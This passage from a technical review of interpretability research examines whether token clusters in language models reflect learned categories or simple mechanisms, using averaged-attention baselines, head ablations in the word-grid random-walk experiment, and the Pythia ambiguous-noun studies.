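Abrahao writes that untrained networks have about a tenth of the category structure of trained ones, but the figures vary widely between models. In OLMo-2 1B, the groups account for 0.2% of the variation before training and 10.8% at the end of the main training run. In the Pythia models, they account for about 3% at the start and 5% to 11% at the end. K-means formed these groups from the class means of the fully trained models, so a low share at the start shows only that the final groups have yet to appear. The untrained vectors may still have other groups of their own.

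Networks with random weights also form clusters. In GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) with random weights of the same overall size as the trained ones, most pairs of tokens in a text have a cosine similarity above 0.9 by the fifth layer. Tokens are much further apart in the trained model, and most pairs above 0.9 are in the same cluster. About half of the tokens fall into clusters in both versions, but the random version's clusters are fewer, larger and tighter.

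Attention makes token vectors more similar because it averages. If random weights make a head's attention nearly even, the head adds nearly the same vector at every position. Take two perpendicular vectors of length 1. Adding the same vector of length 3, perpendicular to both, raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.9. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that in a simplified transformer, repeated attention first gathers vectors into clusters and eventually draws them to a single point.

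Training has to work against this pull, so clusters alone are not evidence that a model has learned categories. Training determines which tokens stay together and which move apart. The algorithm in the GPT-2 comparison also accepted clusters of only two tokens. Repeated words start with similar vectors in both versions of the model, so some of the clusters it found are probably just repeated words.

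High cosine similarity can be misleading in a trained network too. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, Adler and colleagues found that the class means of common tokens have a shared average of length 379 and lie about 115 from it. Two class means whose offsets from this average are perpendicular to it and to each other would still have a cosine of about 0.92. Cosines are therefore hard to interpret unless we subtract the shared average first.

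### Replacing attention with its average

With averaged attention, the network keeps what it has learned, so this null model can separate some mechanisms from others. Adler and colleagues measured how much attention each head gives, on average, when the current token is s and an earlier token is t. In a context with n(t) copies of t, the predicted attention to all of them together is

n(t)·W(s, t) / Σ n(u)·W(s, u)

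where W is the average attention per copy and the sum runs over the different tokens in the context. To predict the head's output, they multiply this weight by the average vector that the head copies from t, and add up the results for all the tokens.

A head that follows this formula is close to a set of skip-trigrams. It can't perform induction, because it gives every copy of a token the same attention, whatever token came immediately before it. A cluster that remained after this replacement would not need induction, while one that vanished might depend on induction, word order, or a module that uses context.

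Adler and colleagues measured class means and loss, not clusters. They started from the embeddings of the 1,000 most common tokens and calculated how each would change from layer to layer, using average attention and the model's own MLPs. In GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the predicted and actual class means had an average cosine of 0.91 after the shared average was subtracted. Running each token through the model by itself gave 0.80. Much of the layout of class means therefore comes from the embeddings and what the layers do to a single token, without context.

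In GPT-2 small, the identity of the current token explains about 90% of the variance in individual vectors at the input but only about 25% by the last layer, if all dimensions count equally. Replacing attention with averages for the common tokens throughout the model raised the loss on ordinary web text by 2.36 nats, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell to about a tenth of its previous value. The loss rose by 9.19 nats on random sequences in which part of the sequence repeats, but did not rise on random sequences without repetition, where context doesn't help prediction.

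These averages are most informative about the start of training. In the Pythia models, Abrahao found that the share of variation between groups rises sharply between steps 32 and 64 and peaks at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps. Adler and colleagues found that averaging attention at step 64 still raises Pythia-160M's loss by less than 0.01 nats. At that step, heads attend to each token almost in proportion to its frequency. Induction heads form later, at around steps 1,000 to 2,000.

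The groups therefore first appear before the model has induction heads and before its heads are selective enough for skip-trigrams to explain much. Specialised attention heads can't explain them either. The embeddings, the MLPs and what the heads copy were all changing by then, so these are more likely sources. The early-training calculations of Im and colleagues would also suggest this. Later mechanisms may still reshape the groups, whose share falls to about 6% in most Pythia sizes over the next several thousand steps, then partly recovers in four of the six sizes.

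### Heads that depart from the average

Adler and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how far their average output for each current token departs from the prediction. The twenty heads with the largest departures include:

- five that write information about position in the text;
- three induction heads;
- five "name movers", which earlier research had linked to copying names;
- four that appear to carry the topic of a document or track constructions such as lists and comparisons;
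- three whose function is unclear.

No head in this list has an established role for one token category, such as numerals or closing quotation marks. But such a head might not rank high anyway. If a head always attended from numerals to other numerals and copied the same information each time, its average output would predict its actual output almost perfectly. Heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token are clearly specialised, but they rank near the bottom for this reason. Previous-token heads also rank near the bottom, because on average their output depends only on which words commonly precede the current one, while the induction heads that use their output rank near the top.

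Some departures from the average carry information about a category. Adler and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with lists of countries and their capitals, each ending with a country and a colon. They recorded the heads' output at the final colon, subtracted the heads' average output for colons, and added the difference to prompts that named a country without any examples. The model's top answer was then a capital city on all 120 test questions, but almost never the right one. Without the subtraction, the heads' output produced no correct answers.

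The vector from the head that showed this most clearly ranked capitals in general far above unrelated words. Capitals from the examples had a median rank of 9 in the vocabulary, other capitals had median ranks of 34 and 37, and unrelated words ranked at about 21,000. The vector could be a general signal for capital cities, which would be evidence of selectivity. Imprecise copying could produce the same pattern, if a head that copies "Paris" also raises the scores of similar words, including other capitals. Capitals from the examples ranked slightly higher than other capitals, which fits imprecise copying, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

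### Damage that falls mostly on numbers

In one ablation, Adler and colleagues removed the position signal that five early heads write into the residual stream of GPT-2 small, but left the model's original position embeddings in place. The loss changed much more when the model had to predict some kinds of token than others.

| Token to predict | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Tokens inside numbers | +0.028 |
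| Beginnings of words | +0.016 |
| Punctuation | +0.002 |
| Later parts of words | −0.006 |
| All tokens | +0.012 |

Removing the same directions from other heads in the first of the two layers involved raised the loss by only 0.0003 nats, and removing random directions from the five heads raised it by 0.0011. The damage therefore came from removing the position signal rather than from disturbing the network in general.

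The output of the five heads depends almost entirely on position, though the table alone might suggest that they are part of a module for numbers. Three of them attend mostly to the first token of the text, and their attention to it changes steadily with distance. Adler and colleagues suggest that this signal helps the model continue sequences, which would explain why the harm is greatest for numbers. The harm to the beginnings of words is more than half as large, so the signal doesn't meet the separability requirement for numbers.

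The effects are also small. A rise of 0.028 nats in loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token by less than 3%. Gemma-2 2B, which encodes position differently, has no such group of early heads. The Pythia models use the same kind of encoding as Gemma-2, so similar damage to number predictions in a Pythia model would need another explanation. An experimenter would also have to check whether the damage was equally large for numbers that don't continue a sequence.

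## Switching off induction heads in the word-grid experiment

Comparisons with chance and averages show how much clustering needs explaining, but not which attention heads produce it. In the word-grid experiment, researchers switched off particular heads and re-examined the geometry. The structure comes from the prompt rather than the training text, so they know which words should end up close together. The experiment is also the clearest case of a simple mechanism replacing most of a more ambitious explanation.

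### Sixteen words on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. (This is not the Park whose group studied the vectors for "bird" and "animal".) They then took a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to a horizontally or vertically adjacent word. The model, usually Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B, received only the list of visited words and had to predict the next one.

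Accuracy is the total probability the model gives to valid next words. If the current word has two neighbours and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, accuracy at that step is 0.8. The average word on the grid has three neighbours, so a model that spread its probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 19%. Llama-3.1-8B reaches about 90% after roughly 1,000 words.

Park and colleagues also averaged each word's activation vectors over the last 50 words of the text, and plotted the 16 means along the two directions in which they varied most. In layer 26 of 32, the plot came to resemble the grid as the text got longer. The same happened with words arranged in a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, presumably because both are fruit, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the plot, as on the ring.

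To measure the match between vectors and graph, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy

E = Σ A(i, j) · ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

where h(i) is the class mean of word i, A(i, j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It is also low when all the vectors are similar, and it is zero if they are identical, so a fall in energy doesn't by itself show that a model has learned the graph. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with standardised vectors, which gave noisier but similar results.

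As the text got longer, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure first and then uses it, by reorganising its representations in a way "that allows the model to perform well". They suggested that the model runs something like an internal search for low-energy vectors.

Park and colleagues considered copying as an alternative explanation. A perfect copier could predict a valid next word whenever the current word had already appeared. If words appeared at random on a 25-word grid, the chance of having seen the current word before would be 1 − (24/25)ˡ after l words, or 98% after 100 words. The model's accuracy rose much more slowly and in two phases, so they rejected copying. But their comparison rules out only a perfect copier. A model that copies but needs several examples before it gives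 a word much probability would also improve more slowly than the formula predicts.

### The heads behind the predictions

Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours on the grid. An induction circuit, which predicts whatever followed the current word last time, will therefore always predict a valid step. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post in the ICLR 2026 blog track, Arditi (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B solves the task this way.

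Arditi first scored all 1,024 attention heads with the standard test on repeated random tokens, using sequences of 32 tokens shown twice. The token that an induction head should attend to is then always 31 places back. If P(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j, the scores are

induction score = average of P(i, i − 31) for i = 33 to 64
previous-token score = average of P(i, i − 1) for i = 2 to 64

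Arditi averaged the scores over 32 sequences and ranked the heads by each score, producing two lists. Arditi then set the outputs of the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads on a list to zero while the model processed random walks of 1,400 words. For the control, Arditi drew four random sets of 32 heads from those in neither list's top 32.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy late in the walk |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 |
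| 32 random heads | About 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | About 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 |

Switching off the top induction heads or the top previous-token heads did far more harm than switching off random heads. Without the top induction heads, accuracy still rose as the text got longer, but without the top previous-token heads it levelled off. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so switching off the previous-token heads may disable many induction heads, including those outside the top 32.

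With the top 32 induction heads switched off, the plot of class means still showed the grid, although accuracy had fallen to 0.40. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads instead made the grid disappear. The grid is therefore not enough for good predictions, although we might expect it to be if the model read the next word off its internal map. Arditi argues that the grid is a by-product of the previous-token heads.

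This is not a double dissociation, because neither ablation removed the grid while leaving accuracy high. Arditi also judged the grid by eye from the plots, so a partial loss of structure could have gone unnoticed. The random heads are a fairly weak control, because previous-token heads probably matter for most text. A stricter control would use heads whose removal damages ordinary prose as much as removing the previous-token heads does.

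### Why mixing neighbours draws the graph

In a random walk, the word that a previous-token head copies from is always a neighbour of the current one. Over many occurrences, each of a word's neighbours precedes it about equally often, so its class mean contains the word's own vector plus an average of its neighbours' vectors. Arditi wrote this as

ẽ(i) = e(i) + average of e(j) over the neighbours j of i

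and applied it once to 16 random vectors with 4,096 dimensions. Before this step, a plot of the two main directions of variation had no visible structure. Afterwards it showed a clear grid, although the calculation involves no learning and no predictions.

A smaller example with six words on a ring shows why this works. The words start with vectors of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions nearly are, so every pair has a squared distance of 2. Mixing adds half of each neighbor's vector to a word's own, so the vector for word 0 becomes e(0) + ½e(1) + ½e(5), and the vector for word 1 becomes e(1) + ½e(0) + ½e(2). Each has a squared length of 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. Their dot product is ½ + ½ = 1, because each contains half of the other word's original vector. The squared distance between them is now 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 1 = 1.

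Words two steps apart share one neighbour, which gives a dot product of ½ × ½ = ¼ and a squared distance of 2.5. Words three steps apart share nothing, so their squared distance is 3. The distances now increase with the number of steps around the ring.

The plot looks even cleaner than these distances suggest. The patterns of variation on a ring are waves, as with the months of the year. Mixing multiplies a wave with n cycles around the ring by 1 + cos(2πn/6), which is 1.5 for one cycle, 0.5 for two and 0 for three. Variance depends on the square of this factor, and the waves with one and two cycles each come as a sine and a cosine. The one-cycle pair therefore has 2 × 2.25 = 4.5 units of variance, out of a total of 5 after subtracting the mean. A two-dimensional plot shows this 90% of the variation as a regular hexagon.

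The Dirichlet energy falls from 24 to 12 in this example. The total of all squared distances stays at 60, so the fall doesn't come from the vectors shrinking together. A single round of copying from the previous word would produce a drop in energy, so the drop is no evidence that a model is searching for a graph's structure.

The same calculation explains why the grid in the real plots is wider in the middle and narrower at the edges. Park and colleagues noticed this and attributed it to how often the walk visits each word, but unequal numbers of neighbours are enough to compress the edges. In the mixing formula, a corner word has two neighbours, each with a weight of ½, while a central word has four, each with a weight of ¼. The squared distance between a corner word and the word next to it is therefore 1.17, compared with 1.5 between two adjacent central words.

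### Where the copied word must go

Arditi's formula adds an exact copy of the preceding word's vector, which a real head cannot do. A head in Llama-3.1-8B passes information through a matrix of rank at most 128, while the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so it can copy only part of the vector. It may also put that part in different directions from the original. Arditi lists this as a limitation.

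In the standard account of induction, the previous-token head writes to a separate subspace so that later heads can distinguish the current word from the one before it. If the copied vectors in the six-word example are perpendicular to all the original ones, adjacent words no longer have anything in common, because the copy of word 1 inside word 0 is perpendicular to word 1. Only words with a shared neighbour become more similar.

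| Squared distance on the ring | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Copy in the same directions | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Copy in separate directions | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

If the copied information and the words' own vectors lay in separate directions, the strongest pattern would divide the ring into alternating words, and on a grid it would resemble a chessboard. The neighbour-mixing explanation therefore works only if the copied information partly overlaps with the words' own vectors.

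Arditi found signs of such an overlap in individual activation vectors. When "math" followed "plane" or "egg", its vector tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the preceding word. But the overlap can't be complete. If the head added an exact copy of the preceding word's vector, "bird" after "apple" would have the same vector as "apple" after "bird", and the model couldn't distinguish the current word from the preceding one.

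### Why the grid appears late

Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many hundreds of words. Arditi lists this delay as another gap in the explanation. Larger samples can't explain the delay, at least in Park and colleagues' version, because their averages always cover the last 50 words. Each word occurs about three times in that window whether the text is 50 or 1,400 words long, so something in the individual vectors must change as the text gets longer.

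Yang, Tanaka and Hu offer a possible answer in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025). They take the attention patterns as given and calculate what many layers of mixing would do. Each layer weakens sharp differences between neighbours more than smooth variation across the graph. In the six-word example, a second round of mixing raises the share of variation in the hexagon from 90% to 99%. Longer texts also help, because a head that averages over all earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours then has more of them to use.

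Their theory also explains why the energy falls without reaching zero. The smooth patterns survive, and they still differ a little between neighbours. Yang and colleagues therefore think the energy falls as a result of mixing, whereas Park and colleagues had proposed that lowering it was the goal of an internal search.

It is less clear which heads would do this mixing. The theorem requires heads that spread their attention over a word's neighbours in proportion to how often each has occurred. An induction head can come close to this, but a previous-token head attends to a single position. Yet in Arditi's experiment, the grid remained after the top 32 induction heads were switched off, but not after the previous-token heads were switched off. Weaker induction heads may have done the mixing, or the theorem may describe the result better than it describes how the model produces it.

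### Whether the model uses the grid

A by-product can still be useful. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) repeated the experiment but removed the grid's directions from the residual stream instead of switching off heads. These directions differ between random walks, so Ransome combined those from ten walks over the same arrangement of words and kept the three that covered 93.3% of the variation.

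Removing these three directions reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and doing both reduced it to 20%, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry accounts for a significant part of how the previous-token heads help the model, but not all of it.

The result shows that the model uses information in these directions, but that information may not be the map, because the directions also help distinguish the words. In the six-word example, removing the plane of the hexagon would make opposite words identical, and a circuit that only copies would fail as badly as one that uses a map. The induction heads may also rely on these directions to identify which word came before each position. Three random directions are a weak control because, on average, they contain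 less than 0.1% of a 4,096-dimensional space. A better control would be to remove three other directions that distinguish the words equally well.

If the model had a usable map, it should be able to answer other questions about the grid. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this in four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They call a representation inert in a given context if it has no causal effect on the model's response there, even when an observer can decode it.

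In their first experiment, the model had to name a valid next word. It usually succeeded when the walk was part of its own response and it only had to continue, but it struggled when the walk was in the user's message and formatting tokens came between the last word and the answer. The class means reflected the graph about equally well in both cases. Induction could explain the difference, because if the current token is a formatting mark instead of the last word of the walk, copying what followed it before will not give a neighbour.

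In the second experiment, Lepori and colleagues followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two rows below it, and then asked for a new case. On the 4-by-4 grid, the models got about 40% right. This is little evidence that they used the grid, because guessing from a short list of candidates would get 33% right. For a rule that moves one row down, the candidates are the neighbours observed in the walk. For the two-row rule, only eight words have another word two rows below them, and the prompt used six of these as examples. If the examples are all different, they contain 12 of the 16 words. Excluding those and the word in the question leaves three candidates, one of which is the right answer.

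Some of the models scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so they could often learn the rule itself. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' vectors reflected the grid less well in the examples than during the walk. Neighbour mixing predicts this, because most words in the examples no longer come straight after a neighbour.

### Two graphs in one text

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that copying is not the whole explanation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a text that switched between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, with the same 16 words in both. When the two graphs were equally common, both were visible in the class means, in perpendicular directions. In their view, an induction circuit would have produced a single blend of the two.

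But a blend can contain both graphs in perpendicular directions. Take 16 words with perpendicular vectors, and let one ring connect each word to the next and another connect each word to the one three places on. Add to each word the average of its four neighbours, two from each ring. This multiplies a wave with n cycles around the first ring by 1 + ½cos(2πn/16) + ½cos(6πn/16). Apart from the constant pattern that centring removes, the largest value is 1.65 for n = 1, so a plot of the first two principal components would show the first ring. The next largest is 1.27 for n = 5, so a plot of the next two would show the second ring. Principal components are always perpendicular, so finding the rings in perpendicular components doesn't imply that the model keeps two separate maps.

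Kowalyshyn and colleagues also took the residual vector at the last word of a grid walk and inserted it at the end of a ring walk that finished on the same word. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours, including neighbours that had never followed the word in the ring walk. But by that stage the vector already contains most of the model's prediction, so inserting it would have the same effect if an induction circuit had copied those neighbours from the grid walk.

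Their other intervention is harder to explain by copying. They averaged the difference between grid and ring walks into one vector and added it at the end of new ring walks. This moved the preference 45% of the way from ring to grid, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. One vector can't list the neighbours of 16 different words. But if the two preferences are about equally strong, cancelling the preference for the ring without creating one for the grid would already count as 50%. Kowalyshyn and colleagues think that induction and some representation of the graph work together.

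### Categories in place of single words

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the version of the task closest to token categories. Each place on its 4-by-4 grid held four similar words, such as animals or foods. The walk moved between places, and each step added to the text one word picked at random from the current place's four. The model was Google's Gemma-2-27B, which has 27 billion parameters.

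Hosseini and colleagues omitted some pairs of words from neighbouring places. If animals are next to foods, for example, the text might contain "cat bread" and "dog rice" but never "dog bread". The model still gave the omitted successors higher scores than words from places that were not neighbours, though the effect was somewhat smaller than for pairs that did occur. Exact copying can't explain this result, because "bread" never followed "dog" in the text.

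Approximate copying might explain the result. The Redwood team found that even in a two-layer model, an induction head also raises the scores of tokens similar to the one it copies. After "dog rice", such a head would raise "bread" as well as "rice". A head might also treat "cat" as a match for "dog". An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities from a more abstract kind of category by putting four unrelated words at each place on the hidden grid, so that they shared only their position. Hosseini and colleagues did not switch off any heads, so their experiment doesn't show which mechanism the model uses.

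They had a further argument against copying, from a 6-by-6 grid with one word at each place. Inserting the test sequence once earlier in the text barely changed the model's scores. But that grid has 60 links, or 120 possible steps counting both directions, and a walk of 1,024 words takes each step eight or nine times on average. Most of the steps would already have appeared several times, so one more example would make little difference to a copying model's scores either.

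### When one token has several successors

In a random walk, every word that has followed the current one is a valid answer, so an induction head can copy any of them. In ordinary text, a word that followed the current one earlier may be wrong now. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences in which the right successor depends on earlier tokens. In a simple example, the sequence switches at random between the chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" is "a" in the second chunk and "b" in the third, so copying from an arbitrary earlier "c" often gives the wrong answer.

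The main experiments used four chunks of eight random tokens, and a harder version grouped these into larger chunks. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to predict both kinds of sequence. When Saanum and colleagues set the outputs of all induction heads to zero, the two smaller models did no better than chance and the largest did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

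Some induction heads, mostly in early layers, attended to all earlier successors of a token. Others, in later layers, learned during the text to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk. Saanum and colleagues traced this ability partly to previous-token heads, which attend one token back. When they switched off one of these heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to earlier successors but almost completely lost its ability to choose those from the right chunk.

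A previous-token head can therefore pass on more than the identity of one token, because the vector it copies may already contain information from further back. Several such heads in successive layers can carry that information forward step by step. This makes it harder to use ablations as evidence for simple rules. If a category cluster disappears when we switch off the induction and previous-token heads, the cluster may depend on copying from the last match, or on a circuit that uses the same heads but identifies the wider context first.

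### From word grids to token categories

The mixing argument also applies to token categories. Words on the grid become similar because they follow one another, whereas members of a category more often share the tokens that precede them. Suppose the digits 4 and 5 always follow "**", two surnames always follow "Mr", and all these tokens start with perpendicular vectors of length 1. If a previous-token head adds a full copy of the preceding token, the squared distance between the two digits stays at 2, as does that between the two surnames, but the squared distance between a digit and a surname rises from 2 to 4. The digits and surnames form two clusters, although no component treats numbers or names differently. The clusters form even if the head writes to separate directions, so the low rank of real heads is less of a problem here than for the grid.

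The cluster of exponents in Pythia-14M consists of susceptibility vectors, whereas mixing changes activations. To use the word-grid result as a guide, an experimenter would have to look for the same cluster in the activations, switch off the previous-token heads and measure the distances again. If the cluster remained, copying by those heads could not be its main cause. If it disappeared, the cause could still be a numeral module that uses information about the preceding token.

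Arditi's experiment also suggests measuring prediction and geometry separately. When the induction heads were off, the grid remained but the predictions failed. A numeral cluster might likewise remain even though the model could no longer predict numerals. The components that form the cluster would then not be sufficient for predicting numerals.

Other parts of the result are harder to apply to digits, because digits already have similar embeddings, whereas the grid words had no relevant connection before the model read the walk. Park and colleagues tested a case like this by putting the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The two main directions of variation still showed the ordinary order of the week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth, but the model learned to predict the new neighbours well. When tokens are already strongly related, the most visible structure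 may have little to do with the current task, and switching off previous-token heads may leave it largely intact.

The groups of class means in the Pythia models appear before induction heads form, so induction circuits can't have created them either. The experiment also hasn't been run on the smallest models. Park and colleagues found similar geometry in a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) ran the word-grid task on models with as few as 360 million parameters, but measured only prediction accuracy. Ablations would also be harder to interpret in a very small model. The 32 heads that Arditi switched off were about 3% of the total, whereas the two previous-token heads and two induction heads in the 3-million-parameter model are a quarter of all its heads, leaving only 12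 others from which to draw a random control.

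## Changing the input to separate meaning from position and form

Ablation can show that a prediction depends on a head, but it often can't show whether the head follows a simple rule or serves a category. Another approach is to leave the network intact and change the text. A head that serves a category should behave the same way when the position, wording or grammar changes but the category doesn't, whereas one that follows a local rule should stop working when its local cue moves.

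Ordinary text rarely separates the two, because a category and its cues usually occur together, as exponents and "\*\*" do in Pythia-14M's clusters.

### Moving a cue and replacing it

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) defines whether a head follows position or words by how its match scores change when two earlier tokens are swapped and the current token stays fixed. The head acts positionally if the scores stay where they were, and symbolically if each score moves with its token. In "the marinated lamb", a head at "lamb" might give "marinated" a score of 4 and "the" a score of 1. If the first two words swap, a positional head gives the 4 to "the", while a symbolic head still gives it to "marinated".

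*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) rates each head on both properties by how closely its new match scores resemble what each property predicts. A head that gives every token the same score fits both definitions perfectly, so a high rating on one property means little unless the rating on the other is low.

A symbolic head may still follow a simple rule. A skip-trigram only needs the cue to appear somewhere earlier, so it can still work when the cue moves. Moving the cue can therefore rule out a previous-token rule but not a skip-trigram. To rule out a skip-trigram, an experimenter has to replace the cue with other words that have the same effect on the meaning, preferably words that rarely occur with the target in the training text.

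It also helps if each explanation predicts a different result. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tests how models retrieve a word that a text has linked to a name, such as "ale" to "Ann". It replaces activations in one text with those from another, choosing the texts so that a lookup by position, a lookup by name and a direct pointer to the answer would each produce a different word.

### From "lamb" to "marinated"

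In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tested how Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M handle ambiguous nouns. They used 504 pairs of sentences, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". Each noun appears in four sentences, two for each meaning, which gives six pairs per noun. People had rated how closely related the noun's two uses were in each pair.

To score a model, Rivière and Trott measured the distance between the noun's activation vectors in the two sentences. They calculated R², the share of the variation in human ratings that this distance explained. R² was 0.15 in Pythia-14M's best layer, the third of six, and 0.52 in Pythia-410M's best layer, the last of 24. The corresponding figure for agreement among people was 0.64.

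They also looked for heads that attend from the noun to the cue, the word that settles the noun's meaning. Heads 1 and 2 of layer 3, written (3,1) and (3,2), stood out among Pythia-14M's 24 heads. Their attention to the cue rose during training at about the same time as R². By the end, (3,2) gave the cue 76% of its attention on average. But the cue comes directly before the noun in all these sentences, so a previous-token head would also attend to it.

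Rivière and Trott used three tests to look for something more:

1. They measured how much attention each head gives to the preceding token in general, and subtracted this from its attention to the cue.
2. In 310 sentences, they put a nearly meaningless phrase between the cue and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb".
3. In 360 sentences, they used cues of other parts of speech. A verb settles the meaning of "case" in "He polished the case" and "He filed the case", and a noun settles the meaning of "broken" in "The glass was broken" and "The promise was broken".

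| Head | Attends more to the cue than to preceding tokens in general | Follows the cue past "sort of" | Follows cues of other parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M (3,1) | During training, but not at the end | Yes | Mostly no |
| Pythia-14M (3,2) | Yes | No, attends to the word just before the noun | No |
| Pythia-410M (1,14) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Pythia-410M, 11 of the 384 heads passed the subtraction test, including (1,11), (1,14), (6,5) and (23,8). The heads that followed the cue past the inserted phrase included (1,7), (1,14), (6,4) and (24,8). Heads (1,7), (1,14), (4,7) and (6,10) attended to cues of either part of speech, though with some preference for one. Rivière and Trott name only some of the heads that passed each test, and (1,14) is the only one they name for all three.

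### A positional rule in the small model

Head (3,2) looks most like a previous-token head. When "sort of" separates "friendly" from "lamb", it attends to "of", which doesn't help identify the lamb. It passed the subtraction test, but that test compares nouns that follow a descriptive word with tokens of every kind, so a previous-token head might pass by working more consistently on nouns than on commas or prepositions. Attention from unambiguous nouns to the words that describe them would be a better baseline.

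The part-of-speech test also moves the cue. In "He polished the case", the verb is two tokens before the noun. The failure of (3,2) here adds little, since we already know that it doesn't follow a cue that moves. The failure of (3,1) is more informative because this head can work across a gap. It seems to respond to descriptive words anywhere before a noun, rather than to whatever determines the meaning. Other heads, mostly in layer 6, attended to the verbs or nouns that served as cues in this test, but almost none attended to both. Pythia-14M therefore seems to handle ambiguity with several narrow rules.

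Rivière and Trott suggest that Pythia-410M's extra parameters allow it to learn more abstract functions, although they describe this as speculative. The larger model also has 16 times as many heads, so an experimenter has more chances to find one that passes several tests.

The location of the best heads suggests a more modest kind of abstraction. Rivière and Trott combined five measures into an index of how consistently a head attends to cues and how closely its attention tracks performance. Three of the top six heads, including (1,14), are in the first layer. A first-layer head receives only the embeddings, so its match score for a pair of tokens depends on which tokens they are and how far apart they are, not on whether "marinated" has settled the meaning of "lamb".

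Head (1,14) could pass all three tests by giving high match scores to descriptive or uncommon words wherever they appear. Such scoring would be the attention half of a large set of skip-trigrams. The high-ranking heads in layers 4 and 6 are better candidates for something more abstract, because they receive vectors that earlier layers have already changed.

### Broad heads that hardly matter

Rivière and Trott then disabled the query and key weights, which determine where each head attends, by setting them either to zero or to their values after one training step. The head still copies information, but with zero weights, where it attends no longer depends on what the tokens are. As controls, they did the same to other heads in the same layers.

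In Pythia-14M, zeroing the weights of heads (3,1) and (3,2), separately or together, lowered R² by 0.03 more than zeroing those of the control heads, on average over training, or about 21% of the intact model's R². When the heads' weights were replaced with those from step 1 instead, the difference was 0.05, or 33%. In Pythia-410M, disabling the six highest-ranking heads lowered R² by only about 0.001 more than disabling the controls, on average across layers, and had no detectable extra effect in the last layer. Rivière and Trott think that other heads may have overlapping functions.

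The heads that mattered most were therefore narrow, and disabling the ones that generalised best had little effect. In Pythia-14M, disabling (3,1) did more harm early in training, while disabling (3,2), which depends more on position, did more harm later. The ablations used only the original sentences, because the modified ones had no human ratings. In the original sentences the cue is always next to the noun, so a previous-token head can do the task that the ablations disrupted in Pythia-14M.

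Rivière and Trott repeated the developmental analysis on nine versions of Pythia-14M with different random seeds. In every version, the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the most attention to the cue was in layer 3 in about half the versions and in layer 4 in the rest. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found that previous-token heads in the same nine versions also form in layer 3 or 4, at around the same point in training. This fits the positional explanation but doesn't prove that the two analyses found the same heads. The agreement across seeds covers only when and where the heads form, not the results for inserted phrases or changes of part of speech. The broad heads of Pythia-410M come from a single training run.

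The heads may also not be specific to ambiguity. Across the nine versions, R² rose along with the model's preference for normal word order, such as "wooden beam" over "beam wooden". Rivière and Trott note that they did not test whether the heads behave the same way when the noun has only one meaning, as in "marinated pork". If the heads do, the category they respond to is something like "nouns with a description".

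### Separating a word from its class

The lamb sentences keep the noun fixed while its meaning changes. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues keep the word fixed while its grammatical class changes, as when "walk" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. They average a word's activation vectors separately for each class and split each average into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

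Here μ is the overall mean, α(i) is what word i adds in both classes, and β(c) is what class c adds to every word. The remainder, γ(i, c), is the interaction specific to word i in class c.

Suppose that, along one dimension, the average for "walk" is 2 as a noun and 8 as a verb, and the averages for "run" are 0 and 2. The overall mean is 3. "Walk" and verbs each average 2 above it, so the first three parts predict 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 8, so the interaction is 1.

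A part of the model that marked all verbs the same way would produce a class effect, while a separate rule for each word would produce an interaction. But a previous-token head could also produce a class effect by copying "to" into verb positions and "the" into noun positions.

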